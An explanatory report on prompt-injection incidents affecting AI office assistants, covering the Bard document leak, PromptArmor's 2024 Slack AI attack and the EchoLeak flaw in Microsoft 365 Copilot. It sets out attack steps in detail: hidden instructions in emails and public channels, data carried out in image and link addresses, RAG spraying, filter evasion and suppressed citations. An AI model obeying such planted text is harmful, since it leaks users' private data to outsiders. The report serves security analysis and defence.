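# Security Incidents Involving AI Assistants in Email, Calendars and Documents

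## How assistants read mail, calendars and files, and what counts as an incident

An AI assistant for office work is a language model built into, or connected to, mail, calendar, chat or document software. It reads a user's data to answer requests, such as summarising a thread or finding a contract. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Google Workspace, Slack AI and ChatGPT with connected accounts all work this way. Some assistants can also send mail, create events or run code, and assistants that take actions are usually called agents. A connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive.

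Most reported security problems with these products since 2024 have been flaws that researchers demonstrated and vendors then patched. A few were actual malfunctions or thefts. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an assistant answers a user's question.

### From request to answer

Suppose that Maya, a project manager, types "what is on tomorrow?" into the assistant in her company's office software. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Her account can open 18,000 emails, 2,400 calendar events and 9,600 files, or 30,000 items in total. That is far too much text to give a model for one question, so the software first searches the items and keeps the best matches, a step called retrieval.

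Retrieval returns twelve items for Maya: six calendar events, four emails, an agenda and a spreadsheet. Maya and her colleagues wrote eleven of them. The twelfth is an email from a stranger who asks to move "tomorrow's call". It matches the question well, and a plain relevance search ignores who wrote an item.

The software then assembles one long text. In Maya's case the text is 6,000 words long: 996 words of standing instructions from the vendor, the four words of her question, and 5,000 words from the twelve items, including 150 from the stranger's email. The model generates an answer from this text, listing six events and adding that one call may move. If the assistant is an agent, the model's output can also contain a command, such as one to send a new invitation. The software carries out the command with or without asking Maya first.

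Microsoft describes broadly the same sequence for Microsoft 365 Copilot and calls the search and the enlargement of the prompt "grounding". Copilot takes the user's request, searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph (the common interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data), adds that material to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and returns the response to the app. A Microsoft training page lists calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings among the material. Copilot can also use the web and anything the user attaches. Users with the Copilot add-on licence now have a switch, on by default, that controls whether Copilot uses work data at all.

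Copilot works with the signed-in user's own permissions, an arrangement called delegated access, so it can reach only what that user can open. Maya can't use it to read the chief executive's mail, but it can reach all 30,000 of her items. Those could include a salary sheet that someone in finance once shared with the whole company by mistake and that Maya has never opened. The twelve items are only what one search returned. If an assistant can search again during a task, text already in the prompt can affect what it looks for, and the number of items at risk is then much closer to 30,000 than to twelve.

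### Instructions in other people's text

Maya can easily tell that her question is a request and the stranger's email is material for answering it, but the model receives both in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a command and a user's input to a database separately, and the database engine then never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

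Software can mark where outside text begins and ends and tell the model not to obey anything inside it, and developers can train models to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures make prompt injection less likely to succeed. David C judges that they impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that has none, and that prompt injection, unlike database injection, may never have a complete fix.

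A designer also can't have the model ignore the email, because Maya wants the answer to reflect a stranger's request to move a call. Microsoft (2025), in an article on its own defences, says that developers put any text into a prompt so that it can influence the output. It therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for instance when data leaks or the assistant does something the user never intended.

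Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the assistant reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. It is called "indirect" because the user doesn't type the manipulative instructions into the chatbot. The hidden text might be white letters on a white page, and it can arrive in an email, a shared document, a web page or the data that a connected tool returns.

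Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when Microsoft had only just announced its Copilot for office software. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. In one test, the assistant read an email containing hidden instructions and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the email spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the hostile text in its long-term notes, which compromised it again in a later session.

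The researchers also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which was a live product. They placed instructions in invisible comments in a web page on their own machine and opened the page beside the chatbot. Bing Chat coaxed a test user playing a journalist into giving a name, then urged the user to follow a link. The chatbot's filter blocked some requests when a user typed them but let them through when they came from the page.

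This was little more than evidence that the method worked. The email experiments used prepared messages instead of a real mailbox, and the paper gives examples without measuring how often attacks succeed. But Greshake and colleagues also named assistants that read mail, hold personal data and can send messages as likely targets for automated theft, and that forecast has held up well.

### How an image address carries data out

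An attacker who wants Maya's data needs a way to get it out as well as a way in. The best-known way out is an image. Assistants often write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. To include an image, the answer gives its web address, and the user's browser requests the image from there as soon as the answer appears. The address can have extra characters after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read the full address in a log.

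Suppose the stranger's email instructs the model to include a picture from his server and to add the title and time of Maya's next meeting to the picture's address. If the model follows the instruction, Maya's browser requests the picture without her clicking anything, and "Harbour bid, 14:00" appears in his server's log. The picture doesn't have to exist, because the request itself carries the data.

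*Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a 2023 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how this could be used to steal a chat conversation. Rehberger rated the flaw only medium severity because the product could not yet pull outside content into the chat and a stranger had no easy way to plant instructions. By then, Microsoft had fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed it in Claude, but OpenAI had declined to fix it in ChatGPT.

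Microsoft's 2025 article lists other ways data can leak. The model can write a link with the data in its URL, which works only if the user clicks it. An agent can send the data directly through one of its tools. It can also leak a single bit by either using a tool or not using it, if the attacker can see which it did.

The usual protection against the image method is an allow-list of permitted web domains. A website can send the browser a content security policy with its pages, and MDN's *CSP*, part of a standard reference for web developers, describes the policy's rule for listing valid image sources. If the stranger's server is not on the list, the browser makes no request to it, whatever address the model has written. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic, meaning that it does not depend on how the model responds. It blocks only the last step, so the model may still have followed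 the stranger's instruction, and the list does not stop data from leaving in an email or a calendar event.

Allow-lists also tend to be broad, because a large office suite loads pictures from many of its own domains. If one of those domains hosts a service that forwards requests to other addresses, data can leave through it. This was the last step in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the leak through a Microsoft Teams proxy that the policy allowed.

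### Four questions to ask of each case

Maya's case has the parts that matter in real ones, and the same four questions bring them out:

- How did the hostile or wrong input get in? Here it was an email, which anyone who knows Maya's address can send. Elsewhere it might be a calendar invitation, a shared file or a public chat channel. Where there is no attacker, the wrong input may be an item that a software fault let through.
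- What triggered it? Maya asked an everyday question and retrieval did the rest. An attack that needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant is zero-click. If it needs a single click on a link, it is one-click.
- What data was within reach? The answer may be the twelve items in the prompt, the current conversation, or everything the user's account can open.
- How did the data get out? In this example it left in an image address. In some malfunctions data never leaves the organisation, and the harm is that the assistant showed or processed something it should have left alone.

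Three of these correspond to what the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the "lethal trifecta": exposure to hostile text, access to private data and a way to send it out. The trigger also matters because it affects how likely an attack is to work outside a laboratory. The assistant may not read a planted email for years if it comes up only when the user asks about an obscure subject.

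### Three grades of evidence

News reports use "leak", "breach" and "vulnerability" loosely, so that a laboratory result can sound like a robbery. Three grades keep the cases apart.

A demonstrated flaw is a weakness that researchers have shown can be exploited but that has no known victims. The evidence is typically a test account, a recording of the attack, and the vendor's acknowledgement or patch. This evidence shows that an attacker could have taken data from the product at the time of the test, but not whether anyone did. There may still be victims nobody knows about, especially when users would see no sign of the attack.

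A malfunction is a confirmed failure in live use with no attacker. Either real users' data went where it should not have, or the assistant handled it against the rules its owners had set. The vendor normally confirms the failure, because an outsider can seldom tell a fault from a badly configured account.

A case is graded as a confirmed theft if an attacker is known to have taken real data, whatever the method. For example, an attacker could steal an access token, which lets one service into a user's account on another without the password, and copy an entire mailbox without sending anything to the language model. Such a case still belongs in the record if the token existed because someone had connected an assistant.

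The grade measures how much is known about actual harm, not how severe the weakness is. A confirmed theft may involve a few mailboxes, while a flaw known only from a demonstration may have exposed every file in a company.

### What CVE numbers and CVSS scores tell

Nearly all coverage of these flaws cites a CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme for one publicly recorded flaw. The programme authorises certain organisations to assign the numbers, including Microsoft, which usually assigns those for flaws in its own Copilot. A CVE number therefore shows that an authorised body, often the vendor itself, accepts that the flaw existed, but not that anybody exploited it.

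The absence of a CVE number shows even less. Cloud companies traditionally kept quiet about flaws in their hosted services unless customers had to act, reasoning that there was no update to install. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers need take no action. The CVE programme's rule is only that assigners "should" publish flaws with the potential for significant harm. A vendor can therefore fix a lesser flaw in an assistant without publishing a CVE number, and a rise in CVE counts after 2024 may partly reflect the change in publishing practice.

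The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring guide of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database scores features of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker needs a password or the victim has to do something. The scores leave out how exposed a particular organisation is and whether attacks are under way. When a vendor withholds details, the database's staff assume the worst, so a flaw published with no details receives a 10.0.

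Two competent raters can also disagree. For CVE-2025-32711, the EchoLeak flaw, the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows a severity score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US database. Both gave it 3.9 for ease of exploitation, but Microsoft rated the flaw critical rather than high because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the record appeared, so that entry reflects what the agency knew at that point.

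A vendor's own severity rating can also be well above the CVSS score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists a later Copilot flaw with a medium CVSS score of 5.3 and a Microsoft severity rating of critical. The CVSS score is lower partly because the attack is complex and requires some user action, but the entry rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high.

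## Slack AI, 2024: instructions planted in a public channel

In 2023 Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs through a feature called Extensions. Johann Rehberger soon found that a stranger's document could make Bard leak the user's conversation. In his weblog entry *4th November 2023*, Willison (2023) called this the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard's access to personal documents.

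In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger put his instructions in a Google Doc because people can share one without the recipient's permission. In his demonstration, a user chatted with Bard and then brought the document into the conversation. Bard followed the instructions and leaked the first 20 words of the conversation through an image address.

Google's content security policy blocked images from Rehberger's own server. But it allowed any address under google.com, and Google lets customers run small scripts at one of those addresses. Rehberger wrote a script there that received the image request and saved the words in a Google Doc. By his own count, he needed ten tries to get the instructions right, so the demonstration proves that the leak was possible but not how often it would have worked.

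Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023. A month later, before a conference talk, he asked for an update, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Google had not changed the content security policy and Bard could still show images, so Rehberger guessed that a new filter kept conversation data out of image addresses.

Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*) and has since added a stricter control. According to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's 2026 write-up of a conference talk, Google now uses its search index to decide which addresses Gemini may open unprompted. An address the model has just assembled from someone's private data would not be in the index. Rehberger expects this to limit large leaks, though an attacker may still get small amounts of data out.

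### The attack on Slack AI

Slack is a workplace chat service. Each customer has a workspace, which its members divide into channels. Any member can search and read a public channel without joining it, but only invited members can read a private one. Some people keep notes in a private channel that has no other members.

Slack AI was an add-on that answered questions about all these messages. For each question it searched the user's private channels and every public channel in the workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published in August 2024 by a company that checks AI products for business customers, describes an attack in five stages:

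1. A user saved an API key, which is a password that one program uses to log in to another, in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel and posted a message there with instructions for the model. Nobody else joined the channel, and other members would see it only if they searched for it.
3. The user asked Slack AI for the key. Retrieval returned both the user's note and the attacker's message, and the software put them into the same prompt.
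4. The model followed the attacker's instructions. It wrote what looked like an error message, with a link inviting the user to log in again, and added the key to the link's address.
5. The user clicked the link. The attacker's server received the full address and, with it, the key.

Slack AI read the private channel on the user's behalf, so the attacker never had to open it. Slack's access rules worked correctly at every stage, because the user was allowed to read both the private note and the attacker's public post. The attacker only had to post somewhere that the user's searches would reach, and didn't need to know the key, since the post instructed the model to insert whatever key it found.

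PromptArmor also argues that an attacker need not know what secrets people have stored. The demonstration only partly supports this. The planted message named the service that the key belonged to, which helped retrieval match it with the user's question, so this attacker had correctly guessed what a colleague would ask about. The same question also brought up other messages about API keys, and PromptArmor inferred from this that an attacker might catch a secret without naming it, which seems likely. An attacker could also post many messages on many subjects, and Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, considered these repeated opportunities a bigger risk than the API key in the example.

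PromptArmor showed a variant that did not require a secret in the prompt. The attacker's message referred to a particular person, such as the user's manager. When the user asked for a summary of that person's messages for the day, the answer included a false login link.

### What the victim still had to do

This was a one-click attack. The user had to ask a question that brought up the planted message and then click the link. Anyone who hovered over the link first would have seen an unfamiliar address with the key in it.

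Still, many careful people would have clicked the link. It appeared in their employer's own software, in answer to a question they had just asked, and requests to log in again are routine at work. An ordinary phishing message at least has a sender the recipient can suspect.

Slack AI attached citations to its answers so that users could see which messages they came from, but checking them would not have helped much. In the API key test, the answer cited only the user's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In the false login test, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly a matter of chance. In early 2025, Slack was still telling customers that results "include citations to the source message", but its current security page reads "may include".

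The need for a click was also more a feature of this product than a general limit on such attacks. Chat programs often fetch a link as soon as somebody posts it, to show a title and a picture. A day after PromptArmor published, Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, pointed out that if a chatbot with access to private data posts a link containing that data, the preview alone can send it to the attacker. Rehberger's advice was that apps that post to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages.

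A way to leak data without a click later turned up in a real product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in a Slack connector that Anthropic had published and no longer supported. Hostile text could lead an agent using the connector to post a link containing private data, and Slack's preview software would then request the address. The entry scores the flaw's severity at 9.3. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor itself demonstrated the method in 2026 on several chat platforms, including Slack and Microsoft Teams. The 2024 attack on Slack AI did not use this method, and the user had to click the link.

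### Slack's reply

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it meant to publish. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that it had found the evidence insufficient.

Slack's first reason was that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, as the citation in the video showed. Its second was that any member can search and view public messages, whether or not they have joined the channel. It concluded, "This is intended behavior."

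PromptArmor published its report the following day. The company complained that a post in a public channel could make Slack AI give away data from a private channel that the poster could not read. It did not object to the search rule. The published screenshots show such a leak, with the key in a private channel and the citation pointing there. The report doesn't describe the first video, so Slack may have been right about what that video showed and still have missed the flaw. Willison took Slack's reply as a sign that it did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

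PromptArmor published its findings only six days after first reporting them to Slack. It justified the speed by pointing to a change Slack had made on 14 August, the day of the report, which let Slack AI also draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. An outsider with no Slack account could then hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor wanted administrators to know that they could turn off the reading of files. However, it had finished its tests before the change, and it called the file attack highly likely without having tried it.

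Slack (2024) announced on 21 August that it had deployed a patch the day before, when the report came out. It said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a similar statement from a spokesperson, in which Slack also promised to notify customers if it learned of any such access.

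The last stage of the main attack and the false login variant can fairly be called phishing. Ordinary phishing relies on the victim to type a secret into the page behind a link. In the main attack, Slack AI generated a link that already contained the key. The attacker could not have written that link himself because he didn't have the key.

Slack did not explain how it had looked for signs of misuse. It could have searched for the planted message unless the attacker had deleted it, but the missing citation would have made it hard to connect the message with any particular answer. The flaw was demonstrated, but no victim is known.

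### When a vendor can call it intended

Slack's reply treated two questions as one: whether users should be able to search public channels, and whether text from those channels should control what the assistant does with private data.

Slack had a good case for searching public channels the user hadn't joined, since an assistant that ignored them would miss much of what people want it to find. Excluding them would not have solved the problem, because the attacker could have posted in a channel the whole company had joined.

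The way the attack worked supports PromptArmor on the main question. Slack's access rules gave the right result for both messages in the prompt, but those rules determine only who can read a message, not whether one person's message can act as a command over another person's data. A colleague who came across the planted post while looking for the key would have found it odd and moved on, whereas the model treated it as an instruction.

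A vendor can reasonably call an outcome intended if the user or customer wanted it, but not merely because each step leading to it worked as designed. If someone posts the wrong date for the office party in an obscure public channel and Slack AI repeats it, the answer is wrong, but the product is meant to find and report public messages. In PromptArmor's main test, the user asked for a key and received a link that would give the key to someone else, which no user would want. Microsoft's rule, that an injection counts as a vulnerability when it affects security, gives the same result.

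The false login link is harder to judge. Slack could argue that this was ordinary phishing by a new route, since the attacker could have posted the same link openly in a channel, and no private data would leak until the user typed in a password. But the assistant had put a stranger's link into a summary of a manager's messages, where the user had reason to trust it, and a vendor should want to fix that too.

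Slack's patch is also evidence against its first reply. The company fixed the flaw but kept the search rule it had defended, and it still tells customers that AI search never surfaces anything that regular search would not. The flaw that PromptArmor reported was therefore separate from the behaviour that Slack called intended. OpenAI similarly changed its position on the image leak in ChatGPT and, by Rehberger's account, later made a fix, as other vendors had.

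### What Slack changed, and what replaced Slack AI

Slack has not said what the August 2024 patch did. Its current guardrails include filtering web addresses to prevent phishing, checking the format of answers, and arranging the material in the prompt to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Address filtering is the most relevant to the 2024 attack, since it could remove the link even after the model had followed the planted message. Rehberger argues that vendors can realistically enforce rules only on how data leaves such a system. How well the filter works depends on whether it allows only known addresses or just blocks known bad ones, which Slack doesn't specify.

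Slack also has content filters, which administrators can adjust. Slack intends the default setting to block prompt attacks, and its other guardrails stay on if an administrator turns the filters off. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes the filters as analysing users' queries. In the 2024 incident, the user's query was harmless and the hostile text arrived through retrieval, so a filter that examined only the query would not have blocked the attack.

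In the same article, Slack acknowledges that human judgment and manual processes used to contain the risks of giving employees broad access to files and channels, and that AI systems now inherit that access while working at a much larger scale. Slack's answer is to keep permissions accurate and up to date. This helps with files that someone has shared too widely, but it would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, in which nobody had more access than they should.

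Slack AI is no longer a separate product. In June 2025, Slack announced that it was moving AI features into its paid subscriptions, and it stopped selling the add-on on its website. Every paid plan includes conversation summaries, but AI search requires one of the two more expensive plans.

In January 2026 Salesforce (2026), which owns Slack, released a rebuilt Slackbot for those two plans. Like Slack AI, it answers questions from messages and files, but it is an agent and can also schedule meetings, create documents and work with a customer's Salesforce records. Salesforce promises that Slackbot always respects the user's permissions, but Slack AI also did so in 2024. After the company announced more than 30 further capabilities, Verdict's *Salesforce nails collaboration with new Slackbot features but security is a concern* questioned whether customers could see Slackbot's actions and whether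 they could reverse any that a user had not wanted.

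## EchoLeak, 2025: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Unlike the Slack AI attack, this one did not require an account in the victim's workspace or a click from the victim. The researchers, who now work as Cato AI Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft recorded it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. The similarly named SearchLeak, which Taler (2026) described a year later in *SearchLeak*, is a separate flaw in the same product that requires one click.

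### From the inbox to the attacker's server

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes the attack in detail on behalf of the team he leads. The attack began with an email to an employee whose company used Copilot. The attacker could send it from any address. The email was only text, with no malware attached, and the employee did not have to open it.

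Nothing happened when the email arrived. Copilot answers only a company's own staff, so the attacker had to wait for the employee to ask it something. In Ravia's account, that question did not have to concern the sender. Some accounts are misleading about the trigger. Goldman (2025), in the exclusive Fortune report *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the attacker as sending the query.

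Copilot then retrieved the email along with company material and put both into one prompt. The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the address of an image. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser requested the image. The address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's list of permitted domains, and that service forwarded the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, who studied the published accounts, note that the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

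The attack could expose the whole conversation with Copilot so far, everything retrieval had fetched for it, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company, but not everything the employee could open. If Maya asks only how to book leave, the other items in the prompt are probably leave policies, and the attacker learns little. If she has discussed a salary sheet in the same conversation, the attack could expose the salaries too. The attacker could not choose when the attack ran, but the email stayed in the mailbox and could work again whenever retrieval returned it.

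An earlier attack on the same product could reach more data. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Johann Rehberger describes how, in early 2024, a hostile email or document made Copilot run new searches of the victim's mailbox, for example for Slack login codes. The victim had to use Copilot on the hostile item and then click a link. Ravia describes no such extra search, so the published version of EchoLeak took only what was already in the model's context.

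### Four safeguards that failed

The first of Microsoft's several protections along this path was a filter meant to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reached the model. Microsoft calls such attacks XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. The researchers got past the filter by wording the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient. Business emails often contain instructions to people, so a filter strict enough to stop this one might well have stopped many harmless ones. Ravia considers such an email very hard, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training filters.

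Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, so that users could not click a link that carried data to an attacker's server in its address. But Markdown has more than one notation for links and images, and the rule covered only the usual one for each. Willison credited Microsoft on his weblog for having the rule and attributed the gap to forgetfulness. A link gave the researchers an attack that needed one click, and they turned to images to remove the need for a click.

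The browser then blocked the image because the researchers' server was not on the allow-list in Copilot's content security policy. The list was long and included every address under the Teams domain. The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation from a stranger's site. A similar service in Teams did not require this. Bard's 2023 leak exploited a similar gap.

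Copilot's last protection was to cite its sources. An employee who asked about leave might have wondered why the answer drew on a stranger's email. But the email told its recipient never to refer to it, and the model followed that instruction. In Slack AI, whether a planted message was cited had been partly a matter of chance, whereas here the attacker could suppress the citation because it was produced by the same model the attacker was steering. The software could have prevented this by compiling the list of sources from the retrieval results, although the employee would have read it only after the data had leaked.

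The gaps in the link rule and the allow-list were ordinary software faults, which a vendor can fix once it knows about them. The citations could also be fixed if the software compiled them itself. The filter has no comparable fix, because it has to recognise an attack from its wording. Ravia also believes that no administrator setting or caution by the employee would have prevented the attack.

### One email for many questions

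The attack worked only if the employee's question led Copilot to retrieve the email, and an attacker outside the company would not know what the employee would ask.

Many retrieval systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with the user's question and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

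A short email on one subject has one vector, so only questions near that subject will retrieve it. If the attacker writes about Maya's harbour bid and she asks about her expenses, Copilot won't retrieve the email. Ravia calls his solution "RAG spraying" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved text). The attacker spreads the same instructions over many subjects, either in many emails or in one long one. Retrieval systems commonly split long texts into passages and give each its own vector, so one long email can be close to many questions. The researchers used one long email.

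The researchers first considered a subtler version. A language model can still read a passage after someone alters some of its characters, but the alterations may move the passage's vector a long way. An attacker could therefore include many altered copies of one passage, each with a vector close to those of different questions. The researchers tested the idea with OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that a text and its altered copy could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.7. That is low for this model, which gave a higher score to the nearly unrelated phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

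The 0.7 figure is weak evidence about Copilot. It is the lowest value the researchers report, and it comes from a model that Copilot may not use. The details of Copilot's retrieval system are not public. Ravia acknowledges that the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it compared vectors at all, so they could not calculate which altered copies would match the widest range of queries.

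The email in the demonstration used a cruder method. It was laid out as a series of guides to subjects that staff ask about at any company, such as onboarding and taking leave, with the same instructions under each heading. An attacker could write it without researching the victim, whereas PromptArmor's attacker had to guess which service's key a colleague would look for. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

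### What "LLM scope violation" adds

Ravia proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), for the step in which the email got at the other material in the prompt. It occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted text make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia sees this as a breach of the principle of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. By that rule, an email from outside a company should not be able to use data from inside it.

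Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection but wants a narrower category within it. He compares it to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than the memory can hold. One kind, the stack overflow, has its own name, and Ravia considers that name important to the invention of stack canaries, which are values placed in memory that change if an overflow overwrites them. Canaries make most stack overflow attacks fail. A precise name for what EchoLeak did might likewise lead to a defence designed for it.

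Willison did not see a new pattern or a need for a new term. In his view, the root cause of prompt injection has always been that a model cannot take into account where its text came from.

"Scope violation" is a narrower term than "injection". In the false login variant of the Slack AI attack, a planted message put a stranger's link into a summary without using any private data, which made it an injection but not a scope violation. Every scope violation is an injection, however, because Ravia's definition requires an attacker's instructions. The term is close to what Microsoft already had in mind when it decided to treat an injection as a vulnerability if data leaks.

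Older security terms describe much of the same problem. Ravia compares Copilot to a kind of Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges even when someone with fewer privileges starts it. This is a standard example of a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority for somebody who lacks it. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data while fetching web pages, applies the idea to language models with one change. An agent serves the user but has trouble separating what the user intended from what the fetched text contains, whereas a traditional confused deputy is unclear about whom it is serving. The comparison also shows a problem with Goldman's definition of a scope violation as the exposure of data beyond what the model is authorised to handle, since Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked.

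Taken literally, Ravia's principle would also rule out useful work. For example, Maya may want to know whether a time proposed by a stranger clashes with her calendar, and Copilot can answer only by comparing an outside email with internal data. This is acceptable because she asked for it. A safeguard would then have to determine whether Copilot was using the calendar because of her request or because of the email, which is the original problem of prompt injection.

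Still, the concept suggests a defense. The model cannot reliably tell where text came from, but the software that assembles the prompt can keep a record. It could then apply stricter rules, such as showing no links or images, to any answer whose prompt included outside mail. Ravia says Aim has built guardrails against scope violations, but he does not describe how they work or report any tests. Aim was already offering clients interim protection when it published, so it had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in naming a new class of flaw.

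### Was it the first?

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and elsewhere the first practical attack on a language model application that adversaries could use as a weapon. His most careful claim, in his answers to readers' questions, is that EchoLeak is the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that depends on a weakness in the AI itself, needs no specific behaviour from the user and does not limit which data can leak.

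Rehberger had three earlier results that bear on this:

- Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* covers an image leak that he reported to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and that Microsoft fixed on 15 June. He later called it zero-click himself. It exposed the conversation, as Bing Chat had no access to a company's mail and files.
- His attack on Bard used an image too and reached a product connected to personal documents. But the user had to bring the hostile document into the conversation, and the demonstration leaked 20 words.
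- The 2024 attack on Copilot came by email and could take other emails, but it needed a click.

None of the three meets all the conditions in the careful version, so that version holds. The broader versions do not. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that people had already seen in a dozen products, and its parts support that description. The image address and the permitted domain that forwards data both date from 2023. Field Effect, a security company, took a middle position that seems the fairest. It traced the technique back to prompt injection but pointed out that earlier demonstrations needed explicit action by the user or had limited scope, while EchoLeak required very little of the user and affected a major business product.

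Reddy and Gujral claim more than Aim's findings support. They call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production. They consider earlier attacks largely theoretical because no confirmed breach followed them. But Rehberger's attacks on Bard and Copilot also took data out of live products in tests, and no confirmed breach followed EchoLeak either.

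The "zero-click" label is fair even though the employee had to use Copilot. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, points out that the employee only asked a question and never clicked on anything. Unlike the Slack AI user, who had a link to inspect, the employee had no decision to make about whether to click.

### From report to fix

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a CVE number for it on 9 April, according to GCVE. Gruss said the company tried a fix that month, then found more security problems around the flaw in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete, and both companies made the flaw public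 on 11 June.

Gruss said the repair took five months, which he thought very long for such a flaw. He attributed this partly to the novelty of the problem, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Novelty doesn't fully explain the delay, because Microsoft had already dealt with a similar report on the same product. In January 2024 Rehberger told the company that Copilot could hide data in invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He sent a complete attack in February, and by early July, again nearly five months later, it no longer worked.

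Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed it to fix the flaw before customers were affected. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* cites Microsoft's advisory as saying that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim also knew of no victims. Microsoft may have been well placed to check, because the image requests went through one of its own services and could have left traces in its logs. However, its statement to Goldman doesn't mention searching them, and an employee would have had little reason to report a broken image.

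### Defences that might have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral analysed EchoLeak from public accounts about two months after its disclosure, and their paper appeared in the AAAI Symposium Series in November 2025. The most useful part of the paper is its set of proposed defences, with estimates of how well each would have worked against the individual steps of the attack, including the final zero-click leak.

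| Defence | How it works | Expected to stop the zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Marks outside text and instructs the model not to obey it | No |
| Provenance gating | Uses only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | No |
| Output policy gate | Allows only approved formats in answers | No |
| Address allow-list | Removes links to unapproved destinations | Yes |
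| Strict content security policy | Limits the browser to the few domains the page needs | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Fetches only addresses that carry a valid, unexpired signature | Yes |
| Human approval | Asks the user before using outside content or contacting outside servers | Yes |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | Looks for personal data and suspicious addresses | No |

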